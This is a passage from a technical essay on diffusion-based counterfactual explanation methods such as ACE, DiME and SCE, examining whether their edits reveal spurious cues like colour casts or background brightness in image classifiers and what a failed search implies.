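An $\ell_1$ penalty is four times as large for the cast as for the patch, while a squared $\ell_2$ penalty is about one-sixth as large. This fits Jeanneret and colleagues' observation that ACE's edits are more local with $\ell_1$ and broader with $\ell_2$. Even when the search finds a cast, ACE's mask can remove it. If an edit contains both changes, the cast is only 4 per cent as strong as the patch, below the mask's usual threshold of 15 per cent, so ACE restores the original colours everywhere except near the patch.

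Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which has 192 colour values, into four numbers. Schrodi and colleagues say that the decoder fills in the high-frequency details and that LDCE does not optimise them. LDCE's search therefore has little control over sensor noise or faint compression traces, and the decoder may replace those in the original photograph with its own.

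Experiments have tested only some of these cues. On the Square images, the classifier relies on the brightness of the whole background. ACE and DiME mostly missed this in the SCE paper, and their edits didn't help to repair the classifier in the CFKD study either. The two studies disagree about FastDiME. SCE found the cue in both studies, so diffusion-based edits can make broad changes in brightness.

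An ablation in the SCE paper shows that sparsity can also help to reveal a cue that covers most of the image. Without its sparsity mechanisms, SCE still flipped the classifier's prediction on every Square image, but the rate at which its edits changed the dominant feature fell from 103.9 to 25.8 per cent of the true rate. The sparsity mechanisms may have helped by forcing each edit to concentrate on one feature.

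The tissue samples are a more realistic test because the hospital shows in the staining and the scanner's characteristics rather than in any one object. ACE's edits changed the dominant feature at 12.8 per cent of its true rate and DiME's at 2.1 per cent, compared with 64.5 per cent for FastDiME and 64.8 per cent for SCE. The dominant feature is probably the hospital, because the original tissue classifier's group accuracy of 55.3 per cent is close to that of a classifier that ignores the disease.

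Evidence on colour is more favourable. ACE's edits pointed to red cheeks, though this is a local change, not a colour cast over the whole image. Delzer and Bender include colour casts among the misleading cues in their comparison, in which CFKD did best overall. That ranking is only indirect evidence because it is based on the accuracy of the repaired classifiers, not on whether the edits visibly changed the cast.

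The experiments measured ACE's and DiME's failures on background brightness. Given how the methods work, they would probably miss sensor noise and compression traces too, but none of these experiments planted either one.

### What a failed search proves

A successful edit proves that at least one image near the original gets a different answer. Such an image may exist even when a search fails to find one. With the same classifier, ACE flipped 3.4 per cent of the Square images and SCE flipped all of them. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME on CelebA-HQ, it flipped 41 per cent of the faces with its default settings and 97 per cent after they strengthened the guidance. The default results alone might have made the classifier seem unusually stable.

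More often, the search finds edits but none of them shows the suspected cue. How much this tells us depends on how reliably the method finds the cue when a classifier does use it. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the classifier uses the cue, and $d$ the probability that the search would then reveal it. If the method never shows a cue that the classifier ignores, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

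$$\frac{(1-d)\,p}{1-d\,p}$$

If a classifier has a 50 per cent chance of relying on a cue ($p=0.5$), and a search that would detect that reliance 90 per cent of the time ($d=0.9$) finds nothing, the chance falls to 9 per cent. With $d=0.1$, it falls only to 47 per cent. Researchers can estimate $d$ by planting the cue in the training data of several similar classifiers and counting how often the same search finds it. A value measured for copyright tags shouldn't be used for colour casts, since ACE did well on the tag and poorly on background brightness.

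A simpler test for very fine cues is to pass unedited photographs through the autoencoder, or add a little noise and denoise them, and then run the classifier again. If many predictions change although the pictures look the same, the classifier depends on something this processing alters. Jeanneret and colleagues use a similar check to choose ACE's noise level, but they treat a changed prediction as a reason to adjust that level rather than as a finding about the classifier.

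Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on a colour cast or a compression trace can test this without a counterfactual search. They can tint a set of photographs, or save them at several compression settings, and count how many of the classifier's predictions change.
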